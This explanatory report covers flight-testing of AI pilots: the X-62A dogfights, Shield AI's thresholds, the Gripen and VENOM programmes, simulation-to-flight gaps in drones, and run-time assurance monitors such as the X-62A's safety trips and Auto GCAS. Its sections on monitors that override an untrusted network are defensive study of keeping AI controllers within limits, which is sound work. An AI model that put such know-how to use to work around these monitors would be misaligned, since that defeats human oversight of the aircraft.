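The officials' statement that test pilots never used the switch to disconnect an agent is good evidence that the agents avoided behaviour alarming enough to make a pilot intervene. It does not show that the agents stayed away from the automatic limits, because a safety trip disconnects the agent without anyone touching the switch. The officials did not say how many trips occurred, or how many fights were flown without a pilot intervening. For a build-up approach, the number of trips per flight would be one of the more useful figures to publish, since it would show whether the agents were getting better at staying inside the limits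 or were relying on the trips to keep them there.

Hefron told reporters that the flights were meant to find a way to test such agents safely in air combat. The flights achieved this, at least for an aircraft with 200 monitored limits and two test pilots on board.

### Shield AI's thresholds and limits

Of the four developers, only Shield AI has given much detail about how it decided an agent was ready. Chris Graham, one of its lead engineers, describes the training in the company's *Autonomy for the World*. It ran around the clock, with millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents. An agent then had to pass tests in a more detailed simulator and on real aircraft hardware before it flew.

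The company expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it started with the advantage, and to be killed in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls, how efficiently it handled g-forces and how accurately it aimed.

At millions of fights a day, luck has almost no effect on the measured kill rate. The rate depends on the opponents, which Shield AI chose. A 90% kill rate would be easy to reach against a weak league, and it would be a poor result for a human expert who starts with the advantage of being behind a beginner. Graham does not say how far above the thresholds the agents scored, or how they did from a neutral start, which was the set-up used to rank the agents in 2020.

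For the flights, the company lists *knock-it-off criteria*, limits set in advance that end the manoeuvre if they are breached. The name comes from the radio call that tells fighter pilots to stop a practice fight. Two of the criteria were a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from other aircraft and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, compared with a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

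The higher floor gives the crew more time to react, because a jet descending at 500 feet per second takes 20 seconds to fall 10,000 feet but only two seconds to fall 1,000. The separation limit gives the crew much less time. At the closing speed of the head-on passes, an aircraft aimed straight at its opponent would go from 2,000 feet away to 1,000 in under 0.6 seconds, which is hardly enough for a person to notice, decide and act. The planned flight paths therefore have to prevent a collision in a head-on pass, though the limit can still define what counts as a failure.

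The flights led to a correction in how Shield AI's agent closed in for a gunshot. Pilots reported that it was too aggressive, which made the fight difficult to fly for real. They suggested a rule of thumb that the aircraft should approach more slowly as it got nearer. The engineers built this constraint into the training, and the company says that precision and safety improved on the next flights, but it gives no figures.

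The aggressive agent had presumably met the company's thresholds, since agents had to meet them before flying. So a high kill rate in simulation had not revealed the problem. Judging the agent by kill rate might even have rewarded its aggression, as the AlphaDogfight scoring did. The problem emerged only when a pilot in the air objected, and that objection then became part of the training. Shield AI calls this cycle "fly-fix-fly". Gray said that until you fly, "it's all guesswork", in the Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024).

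### Who won

The results of the September 2023 dogfights are not public. When the Department of Defense revealed the flights in April 2024, officials refused to give the ratio of wins to losses, citing "national security reasons" to Defense One and classification to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hefron also argued that who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance", because the first flights had many test objectives.

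He is right that a win rate would have been a poor measure of whether the team could test safely. But most of the thresholds Shield AI set for its agents were win rates, and the obvious question about any learned pilot is whether its simulated win rate holds up in the air. The Air Force can answer that, but the results are secret. Officials also said that the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation, but they didn't publish how large the differences were. Those figures would be useful to people outside fighter aviation.

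Partial answers came out anyway, mostly from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. In December 2023 he said that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He attributed this to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best human and a microsecond for the AI. The microsecond figure is an exaggeration for agents of this kind, since those in the AlphaDogfight Trials could issue a new command only every 20 milliseconds.

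On 2 May 2024, Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A against a crewed F-16. He pressed a button on the stick to start the automation, and according to Hatch and Kozaitis, neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls during the flight. Six days later, in remarks reported by DefenseScoop, Kendall said the F-16 pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience and called the contest "roughly an even fight". He added that the automation would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

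"Wins routinely" is hard to reconcile with "roughly an even fight". The December remark may have covered simulations, set-ups that favoured the AI, or different agents. The May flight was also a small sample. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'* reports that the flight tested three versions of the agent in about 10 to 12 situations, or roughly four per version. Even if a single agent had flown the same situation ten times, an agent with a 70% win rate would have about a 15% chance of winning five or fewer. Kendall was also a strong advocate of the uncrewed combat aircraft that this work was meant to support, so he may have exaggerated the AI's performance, although "even" is a modest claim.

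The Los Angeles Times reported the day after his flight that some versions of the programs were already beating human pilots, and that the X-62A had made only about two dozen similar flights since September. It described the programs as learning quickly from each engagement. According to Shield AI, however, the programs improved because engineers changed their training between flights.

### The Gripen flights of 2025

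There is only one X-62A, and it spent part of the following years on related work. In September 2024, the school used it to test a system that automatically enforces flight limits while a human is at the controls (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Lockheed Martin later flew an agent that evades missiles in the X-62A, as part of a project called Have Remy (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026).

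Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab made three test flights with Centaur, a learned pilot from the German company Helsing, in a Gripen E, a current production fighter. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the flights under Project Beyond. According to Saab (2025), Centaur controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres in fights beyond visual range and signalled to the human pilot when to fire.

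In long-range combat, pilots fight with radar and missiles, and mainly decide when to approach, shoot and turn away. A collision is much less likely than in a dogfight, so these tactics are a safer place to start testing. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human pilot on the third flight. The team varied the scenario and took away some of the agent's essential data, according to GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*.

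Going from a first flight to a live opponent in a week is very fast. ACE took nine months, but the two are hard to compare because ACE's live opponent came within gun range. Like the Americans, the companies announced what the agent did but not how well it performed. Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, reported in June 2025 that more tests would follow. Neither company appears to have published scores from the first three flights or an account of any later ones.

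### Finding the target with a real sensor

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School's HAVE HEAT project tested an agent that used a real sensor instead of receiving its opponent's exact position. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat. The agent used the pod's data to fly the X-62A into position to intercept a T-38, a crewed jet trainer. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

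The task is hard because this kind of sensor gives a good direction to a heat source but, unlike radar, does not directly measure its distance. According to Search, the sensor can also lose a target that does not stand out against the sky. A policy trained on exact positions has no experience with targets that disappear for a second and reappear.

In the 2024 dogfights, human operators locked onto the target while the agent flew. This time the agent did both, according to an Air Force spokesman cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. That removes one of the biggest simplifications in the earlier flights but introduces another, because the agent was intercepting a trainer, not fighting it. The reports do not make clear whether the T-38 tried to escape. They also give only the number of intercepts the agent completed, 27, and not the number it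 attempted, so its success rate is unknown.

Lockheed Martin's Ron Fehlen said the flights showed that the company's AI could do the job "effectively and reliably". The flights did show that the AI could do the job repeatedly, but judging its reliability also requires knowing how many attempts it made.

According to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the team finished all the ground testing for HAVE HEAT and a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, within three months. Among other things, HAVE HOLIDAYS tested safety rules to keep an agent within limits set by its users.

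### Standard F-16s and the AIR programme

A single, heavily modified aircraft is not enough to test many agents, or to test several flying together. The Air Force and DARPA therefore converted a group of ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model, after the F-16's nickname). The kit connects to the flight controls and mission systems but leaves the jet's core software unchanged, according to DARPA (2026). A pilot can change between human and AI control by flipping a switch. The aircraft also needed a way for the AI to set the thrust, since pilots normally move an F-16's throttle by hand.

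The preparation again went from simulation to ground to air. Simulated fights began in 2024 with one aircraft against another and progressed to two against two, both within and beyond visual range, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight* reports that engineers also had to make sure the program's commands could not take the aircraft outside its limits or subject the human pilot in the cockpit to more g-force than a person can stand.

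After months of ground tests, human pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they worked with the new equipment. An agent then took control in the air in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. This sequence applied the build-up approach to the aircraft itself. If an agent had flown first and something had gone wrong, it would have been hard to tell whether the agent or the new equipment had caused the problem.

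DARPA announced the flights on 16 July but did not say how many there were or describe the manoeuvres. It presented the pilot's switch as the safeguard and mentioned nothing like the X-62A's 200 automatic limits, although the engineers' work on unsafe commands suggests that VENOM has some automatic protection. The extent of that protection will affect how freely developers can change their agents. On the X-62A, they could load a new network within hours because safety did not depend on the network being good. If VENOM relies more on the pilot to catch mistakes, the teams may have to check each new version more carefully before it flies.

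The aircraft will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which follows ACE. AIR moves from close dogfights to fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. According to Search, its agents will have to handle incomplete information and conditions that drift from those they trained in. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and AIR's programme manager, said in the July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in modern warfare. The July flights show that the test aircraft work, which was necessary before AIR researchers could begin studying those questions in flight.

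The X-62A will keep flying alongside VENOM. The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* describes the X-62A as a developmental sandbox and VENOM as offering something closer to an operational jet. Engineers are now fitting the X-62A with a new radar and expect to finish the installation, ground tests and limited flights by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests in early 2027. The Test Pilot School had hoped to settle on three research scenarios for the next two fiscal years at a symposium in August, but it received more than 30 proposals, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

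## Why does a pilot trained in simulation fly differently in a real aircraft?

Training fits a policy to a simulated aircraft, which never matches the real one exactly. The *simulation-to-flight gap* is the resulting difference in how the policy behaves. The Air Combat Evolution team saw such differences on the X-62A but published no figures for them. Most of the public evidence about the size of the gap comes from small drones, because researchers who work with them publish figures and can run tests that nobody would attempt in a fighter, such as flying a policy that may well crash.

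### Where the differences come from

A simulator calculates the forces on an aircraft from formulas with measured coefficients, and both can be wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* estimated the coefficients for a small interceptor drone from three flights. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting model scored about 0.8 for lift in the best flight, but under 0.3 for rolling moment and about 0.1 for side force. The drone's developers judged this good enough to start training.

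After the flight tests, the developers also found a bug in the training simulator's formulas that had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The policy had intercepted real targets anyway. The developers reasonably take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a successful flight is weak evidence that the simulator was right.

Delay is another source of the gap. A simple simulator carries out each command at once, whereas in a real aircraft the command passes through electronics and then a motor has to change speed. In flight, a policy trained without this delay gets no immediate response to its first correction, so it corrects again and the aircraft overshoots. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of two quadcopters chasing each other, measured the lag on about 50 manually flown trajectories for each drone, then added delays of 45 milliseconds for thrust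 and 30 for rotation to its simulator.

Sensors add errors that a simulator may leave out. The interceptor's developers simulated camera noise, lag and gaps in detection, but not false detections. In the first test against a real target, the drone chased something else, perhaps a bird or another aircraft. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) found that propeller vibration at high speed pushed the accelerometer on their racing quadcopters past its limit of 16 g, so they mounted the electronics on gel pads.

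Motors and control surfaces also have physical limits. In simulation, a policy may command full thrust and then no thrust one step later. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...* that a simulated drone can keep flying under such commands, but a real one cannot carry them out and may become unstable.

Even if the simulator's physics is perfect, an input in flight can fall outside the range covered in training. Early versions of the interceptor's policy took the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In training, every engagement ended at a time limit. In flight, the controller ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the clock soon passed every value in the training data, and the drone behaved unpredictably. Training adjusts a network's weights using only the inputs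 in the training data, so it does not constrain the output for clock values far beyond them. The developers removed the input, which had not helped the policy.

Chen and colleagues trained two networks, an *actor* that flies and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. They gave the time only to the critic, which is a safer use of a clock because the critic is used only in simulation.

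The interceptor still had the problem without the clock, because its policy also depends on a filter that estimates the target's position from camera detections. In two of eight flights against a moving virtual target, the drone steered away and the team aborted the attempt. The developers think the filter had estimated a distance far outside the range used in training.

### Measuring the aircraft

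*System identification* means measuring the real aircraft and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Chen and colleagues did this for a very small quadcopter. They measured its mass, its inertia (resistance to rotation), how quickly its motors change speed, and the thrust coefficient $k_f$ in

$$f = k_f\,\Omega^2$$

where $f$ is the thrust of one propeller and $\Omega$ is how fast it spins. They then checked, for each parameter, whether it also helped to vary the value during training. For mass and inertia, which are easy to measure, varying the value made the policy worse. The motors' speed of response mattered little either way. Errors in the thrust coefficient noticeably hurt real flight, and there variation helped.

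A separate experiment in simulation also suggests that thrust is a source of the difference. *AirGym* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took a trained hovering policy and changed one property of the simulated drone at a time. With 25% more inertia, slower motors, turning forces weakened by 20%, or rotation readings delayed by 20 milliseconds, the drone still returned to its height after a push, to within a hundredth of a millimetre. But a 20% error in the throttle needed to hover left it 64 centimetres too low or 43 centimetres too high, depending on the direction of the error. The test covered only hovering, though, and a delay could matter much more in a fast turn.

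### Discouraging jerky commands

Better measurements do not stop a policy from using commands that only a simulated motor can follow. Developers therefore often add a term to the reward. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{smooth}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards the job itself, such as following a path, and $r_{\text{smooth}}$ falls as $\lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert$, the size of the change from one command $u_{t-1}$ to the next, $u_t$, grows. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts. If $\lambda$ is too high, the drone can't make the sharp turns that a difficult path needs.

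Such a penalty does not guarantee smooth flight. The fixed-wing interceptor's reward subtracted points for large changes in any of its four controls, but its policy still swung the rudder back and forth in flight, as it had in simulation. The developers found that the swings grew almost in proportion to the estimated distance to the target. When they fed the policy a false distance, the swings changed to match it, whatever the real distance was.

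The researchers tried several explanations for the drone's swinging, but none worked. Swinging might have helped it judge distance, but the drone still swung when they simulated a perfect camera. The swinging might also have acted as an airbrake, but the airspeed was much the same without it.

### Training on a range of aircraft

*Domain randomization* deals with errors that measurement leaves behind. At the start of each simulated flight, the training program draws new values for some of the simulator's parameters, so the policy has to fly many slightly different aircraft. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

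$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]\right]$$

The inner part is the ordinary training objective, the expected sum of discounted rewards when the policy $\pi_\theta$ flies one simulated aircraft. The symbol $\xi$ stands for that aircraft's parameters, such as its mass and thrust, and $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the program draws them. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over those aircraft. Without randomization, $p(\xi)$ allows only one set of values, and the formula reduces to the ordinary objective.

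Training for a high average score across a range of aircraft discourages a policy from relying on one exact thrust value, because such a policy will crash some of the aircraft and score badly. But a policy that has to cope with both weak and strong motors, without knowing which it has, must fly more cautiously than either would require. A policy can also have a high average score and still crash a few extreme aircraft in the range.

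Ferede and colleagues measured this trade-off with two racing quadcopters, the 3-inch and the 5-inch. The 3-inch has only about half as much thrust for its weight as the 5-inch. For each drone, they trained four policies with different amounts of randomization. They multiplied each measured parameter by a random number between $1-p$ and $1+p$, with $p$ set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. At $p = 0.1$, for example, the 3-inch drone's thrust parameter of 14.3 varied between about 12.9 and 15.7.

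Each policy then flew a seven-gate figure-eight course three times, for 12 seconds each time. The team also repeated every flight in simulation from the same starting conditions. The scores below are averages over the three flights. The reward roughly measures progress towards each gate in metres, with a small deduction for fast rotation and a larger one for a collision.

| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
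|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.9 | 8.1 | 99.3 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 95.4 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 89.6 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 62.9 |

Policies trained without randomization had the best scores in simulation but failed in real flight. They passed between 5 and 13 gates, while those trained with it passed between 35 and 49. The best real scores came with 10% randomization, and more made the drones slower.

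The gap between simulated and real scores was smallest at 30%, mostly because those policies' simulated scores had dropped, and they still flew worse than the policies trained at 10%. A small gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a policy flies well, since a developer could reduce the gap by making the policy worse in simulation.

The evidence that 0% fails looks strong, since it failed on both drones and in all six flights. The evidence that 10% is better than 20% is weaker. On the 5-inch drone, the two scores differ by less than one point, and the 20% policy passed slightly more gates. Each setting also seems to have had only one trained policy per drone, and a second training run might have reversed such a small difference.

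Randomization did not help with aircraft outside its range. When Ferede and colleagues tested policies trained for one drone in a simulation of the other, almost every flight ended in a crash, even with 30% randomization. They also trained a policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. It flew both, but scored lower on each than any of the randomized policies trained for that drone alone.

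Huang and colleagues tested randomization by adding random forces and timing errors during training, then flying a quadcopter along a figure-eight path outdoors in a moderate breeze. Randomization cut the drone's relative tracking error from 0.073 to 0.043 at 1.6 metres per second, a reduction of 41%, and from 0.11 to 0.082 at 2.5 metres per second. Their summary includes the 41% reduction but omits the success rates, which rose from 30% to 60% at the lower speed and from 20% to 50% at the higher one.

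How much to randomize is still largely guesswork. The interceptor's developers increased the variation to 30% as training went on, a value they took from other work. They acknowledge that this much variation reduces performance and may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to choose a separate range for each parameter than to apply one percentage to all of them.

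### Racing in other drones' wakes

Varying a simulator's parameters cannot add a force that it does not calculate. For example, when quadcopters race close together, each one flies through air that the others have pushed downwards. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) added a rough model of this *downwash* to their simulator, then checked in real flight whether it mattered.

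Two drones flew in circles, one 0.5 metres above the other, with 15 flights in each set-up. If the lower drone's policy had trained without downwash, the air pushed down by the upper drone's rotors, it had trouble holding its height when it followed the upper drone. If it had trained with downwash, it kept its height and sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air. Adding even a crude model of the missing force to the simulation changed the policy's behaviour in the right direction.

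For the races, the team trained one policy to fly against up to three opponents, varying thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%, and adding a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds. These ranges are narrower than the interceptor's 30%, probably because the team had an accurate model and flew identical 220-gram drones. The policy then raced on a 75-metre indoor track without further training.

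In real races between four copies of the policy, each drone flew until it finished or collided. The drones completed 91% of the course on average, compared with about 90% in simulation. The policy also flew five one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. It finished all five, while he completed 53% of the course on average. Both finished every time when flying alone. Schaepper said that falling behind early pushes human pilots into riskier flying.

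Completion matched closely between simulation and reality, but the policy flew more slowly in the real aircraft. Its best real lap, flown alone from a moving start, took 5.10 seconds, while its average lap in simulated four-drone races took 4.96 seconds.

These races mostly tested the model of the aircraft and barely tested the sensors, because 42 cameras around the room tracked every drone and sent the positions to the policies. Ferede and colleagues and Tang and colleagues also used similar camera systems. The interceptor had to find its real targets outdoors with its own camera, and did much less well. It hit a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts, a moving virtual target in four of eight, and a real aircraft in three of six. The tests differ too much to prove that the camera was the main reason, but its developers complained most about perception.

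### How to measure the gap

To measure the gap on one flight, testers can take the aircraft's recorded position, speed and attitude at the moment the policy took over, start a simulation from that state, and let the same policy fly. They can then compare the two paths, for example with

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left\lVert p_t^{\text{real}} - p_t^{\text{sim}}\right\rVert^2}$$

where $p_t$ is the aircraft's position at step $t$ and $N$ is the number of steps. The result $d$ is a typical distance between the real aircraft and the simulated one at the same moment.

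If $d$ stays small for a whole flight, the simulation was good for that flight. A large $d$ is harder to interpret, because a difference in speed alone can produce it. In Ferede and colleagues' experiment, the 3-inch drone flown by the 10% policy averaged 7.1 metres per second in reality and 8.5 in simulation. After 12 seconds, the real drone would have been about 16 metres behind even if it had followed exactly the same line through the gates. Testers therefore also need to compare how well the aircraft did the task in simulation and in reality.

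Another option is to test the aircraft model by itself, by feeding the recorded commands into the simulator instead of letting the policy choose new ones. A policy constantly corrects errors, including errors in the model, so a replay with the policy in control can make a poor model look better than it is. In a related check, the interceptor's developers fitted their aerodynamic model to one flight and used it to predict the forces in another. The predictions followed the general trend but had sizeable errors.

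A single score can also hide a gap between simulation and reality. Tang and colleagues flew a quadcopter that tried to keep a second one in view while the second tried to escape. They then repeated the ten flights in simulation from the same starting positions. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1% of the time in reality and 63.8% in simulation, but both drones were slower in reality. The pursuer's top speed (95th percentile) was 10% lower than in simulation, and the evader's was 16% lower, perhaps partly because the simulator left out drag. These errors may have partly cancelled out in the score, since a slower pursuer was chasing a slower evader.

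The results also varied about three times as much between real flights as between simulated ones. The real flights lasted almost 90 seconds on average, and the simulated ones lasted at most 16 seconds. Averages over longer flights should normally vary less, so the simulation probably missed some of the variation in real flying.

Comparisons also need the same definition of success in simulation and in real flight. In simulation, the fixed-wing interceptor had to come within 3 metres of its target. Against real aircraft, human pilots took over to prevent a collision, and the developers used video and other records to count three attempts as interceptions. They estimated the distances in the video images at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The drones probably came closer than that, but some of the three attempts might not have counted in simulation.

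Developers mostly use simulation to choose which policy to fly, and for that purpose it only has to rank policies correctly. Ferede and colleagues compared four policies, which make six pairs. On each of the two drones, the policy with the better simulated score also flew better in three of the six pairs, which is no better than chance. All three errors involved the policy trained without randomization, and simulation ranked the other three policies correctly.

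Among the policies that worked in the air, the one with the highest simulated score also flew best. But the policy that failed in the air had scored higher than any of them in simulation, so a developer who chose by score alone would have picked it. Testing the policies in deliberately altered simulators would probably have exposed it.

Chen and colleagues found a milder case of the same problem. Training on larger batches of data had little effect on their simulated results but improved real flight. A team that tested only in simulation would have had little reason to use larger batches.

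To check whether simulation ranks policies correctly, testers have to fly some of the policies that did badly in simulation as well as the best ones. Geles and colleagues report an average crash rate in simulation of 23% with their method, compared with 78% for policies trained to fly alone. Their published race results cover only the better policy, so this ranking has not been tested in real flight.

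### Have Remy

Have Remy, a 2025 project at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, tried several of these methods on a fighter. Students at the school worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, to train agents that steer an aircraft away from missiles. The main aim was to develop a method for training and evaluating such agents. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) traces the project's name to the rat in *Ratatouille*, who helps a cook by controlling his movements.

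Lockheed Martin first developed dozens of agents, according to the magazine Aerospace America, which interviewed participants. The agents practised in simplified simulations with randomized conditions. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training included billions of simulated missions, run within hours. The best agents moved from low-fidelity to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulation. At the high-fidelity stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air.

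At least five agents flew the X-62A, over about six flights in the autumn of 2025. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or roughly 17 a flight. The two-person crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and started the test. The agent then tried to dodge a missile that existed only in software, so the flights did not test whether an agent could detect a real one. Each test ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit, and the crew then took back control.

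Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that the agents mostly behaved as expected. They rolled upside down and pulled, for example, or weaved from side to side. But at times they did things a fighter pilot would not recognise as missile evasion.

First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, sat in the front seat during a flight he called "extremely nauseating". He described how the agent turned left. A pilot normally banks left and pulls back on the stick, but the agent banked right and pushed the stick forward. This also turns the aircraft left, but it lifts the crew out of their seats (negative g). The turn then became a dive.

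The agent may have flown the same negative-g turn in simulation, where it could have been a good way to avoid a missile, so this manoeuvre is not necessarily an example of the simulation-to-flight gap. But the simulator could not reproduce the turn's effect on the people on board. A student in a cockpit on the ground can watch an aircraft push into such a turn without feeling it. Developers can add a penalty to the reward to discourage these turns, but they have to know it is needed. They may not want the penalty for an aircraft with nobody on board.

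Everyone Aerospace America interviewed agreed that the transfer from simulation to flight had succeeded, meaning that the method had produced agents that could go from simulation to a real aircraft. Success in this sense did not require the agents to evade every missile, and in some scenarios evasion was impossible. Lockheed Martin describes the transfer as robust.

That is a reasonable aim for a first project, but it is a loose test. An agent can fly just as it did in simulation and still be hit, or evade a missile with a manoeuvre that the simulation never predicted. A stricter test would set a limit in advance on how far the real flight may differ from the simulated one. Lockheed Martin mentions new monitoring algorithms that could have supported such a test, since they assess how closely an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the air, but it has not published their results.

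If the team flew only agents that had done well in simulation, the flights also cannot show whether the rejected agents would have flown worse. The experience with the racing quadcopters suggests that some might have flown better.

The X-62A may also have made the transfer from simulation easier. Unlike an ordinary fighter, it can imitate a chosen aircraft model, as it did for the first dogfighting agents. If that model is close to the one in the training simulator, the difference between simulation and real flight is smaller.

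Lockheed Martin also used the flights to improve the simulation. Its engineers recreated the agents' real behaviour in simulation, corrected problems, and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist points out that it is unclear whether the project repeated this cycle or went straight from training to flight. If the agents changed between flights, the 100 test points cover several versions, with fewer results for each.

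Skunk Works used the same simulation engine, Supermassive, to create the agents for the X-62A's intercepts in April 2026, according to AIN's *USAF Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026). Those agents had to work from a real infrared sensor, so they faced a difference between simulation and reality that Have Remy, with its simulated missiles, had not tested.

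## How can a learned pilot be kept within safe limits in flight?

Engineers can place a second, simpler system between the learned pilot's network and the aircraft's controls to override the network near a limit. This is called *run-time assurance*, and the X-62A's safety trips are one form of it. It is useful because nobody can check a network's behaviour in every state it might reach, even though better simulation narrows the gap between training and flight.

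### Switching before it is too late

A run-time assurance system has four parts. An untrusted controller generates a command, and a monitor checks where the aircraft is and where it is heading. A trusted backup controller has a safe manoeuvre ready, and a switching rule determines which command reaches the aircraft. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, an unchecked conventional program or a person.

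The switching rule cannot simply wait for the aircraft to reach a limit. Suppose a jet in a shallow dive is 100 feet above its minimum altitude, or floor, and descending at 200 feet per second. It has not broken the limit yet. If it pulls 4 g at once, about 1 g holds the aircraft up and 3 g (97 feet per second squared) slows the descent. Levelling off then takes

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{200^2}{2 \times 97} \approx 206 \text{ feet}$$

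so the jet will go through the floor whatever anyone does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore separate states that merely satisfy the limits now from *safe* states, from which the aircraft can stay within the limits for good. The monitor has to switch while the aircraft is still in a safe state.

Calculating all the safe states in advance quickly becomes impractical for a complicated aircraft. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during flight, each time from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a condition the aircraft can maintain, the current state is safe. That condition might be hovering for a drone, or flying in circles for a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving.

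Under this arrangement, an aircraft that starts in a safe state stays within its limits whatever the network commands, because the backup takes over whenever the next command could lead out of the safe states. Engineers have to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, and that they work quickly enough, but they don't have to prove anything about the network's weights. At 50 checks a second, for example, a jet descending at 500 feet per second drops 10 feet between checks, and the safety margin has to allow for that.

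As with the safety trips, engineers do not have to start again when developers change the network. Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex. But the proof covers only the stated limits, so a network that dived at the altitude floor once a minute would be kept safe but would still be useless. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

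### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has protected F-16s from their human pilots' mistakes since late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a stored terrain map to predict the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now. When that path touches a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the terrain.

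In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called on the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the counts were made at different times. The laboratory also reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according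 to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. This order makes sense for a system that can take the controls away from a fighter pilot. If its navigation unit failed, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. It is therefore required to do nothing when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It must also not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or at an excessive angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

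To define when an automatic recovery interferes with the pilot, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery does not interfere if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. The last possible moment is when a recovery would leave the jet just scraping the ground.

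This method does not require a human pilot. The prediction depends on the aircraft's state, regardless of whether a blackout or a badly trained network put it there. The 1.5-second limit comes from human pilots, though. With nobody on board to interrupt, designers could choose an earlier recovery if they were willing to give up some of the airspace near the ground.

### The ASTM practice

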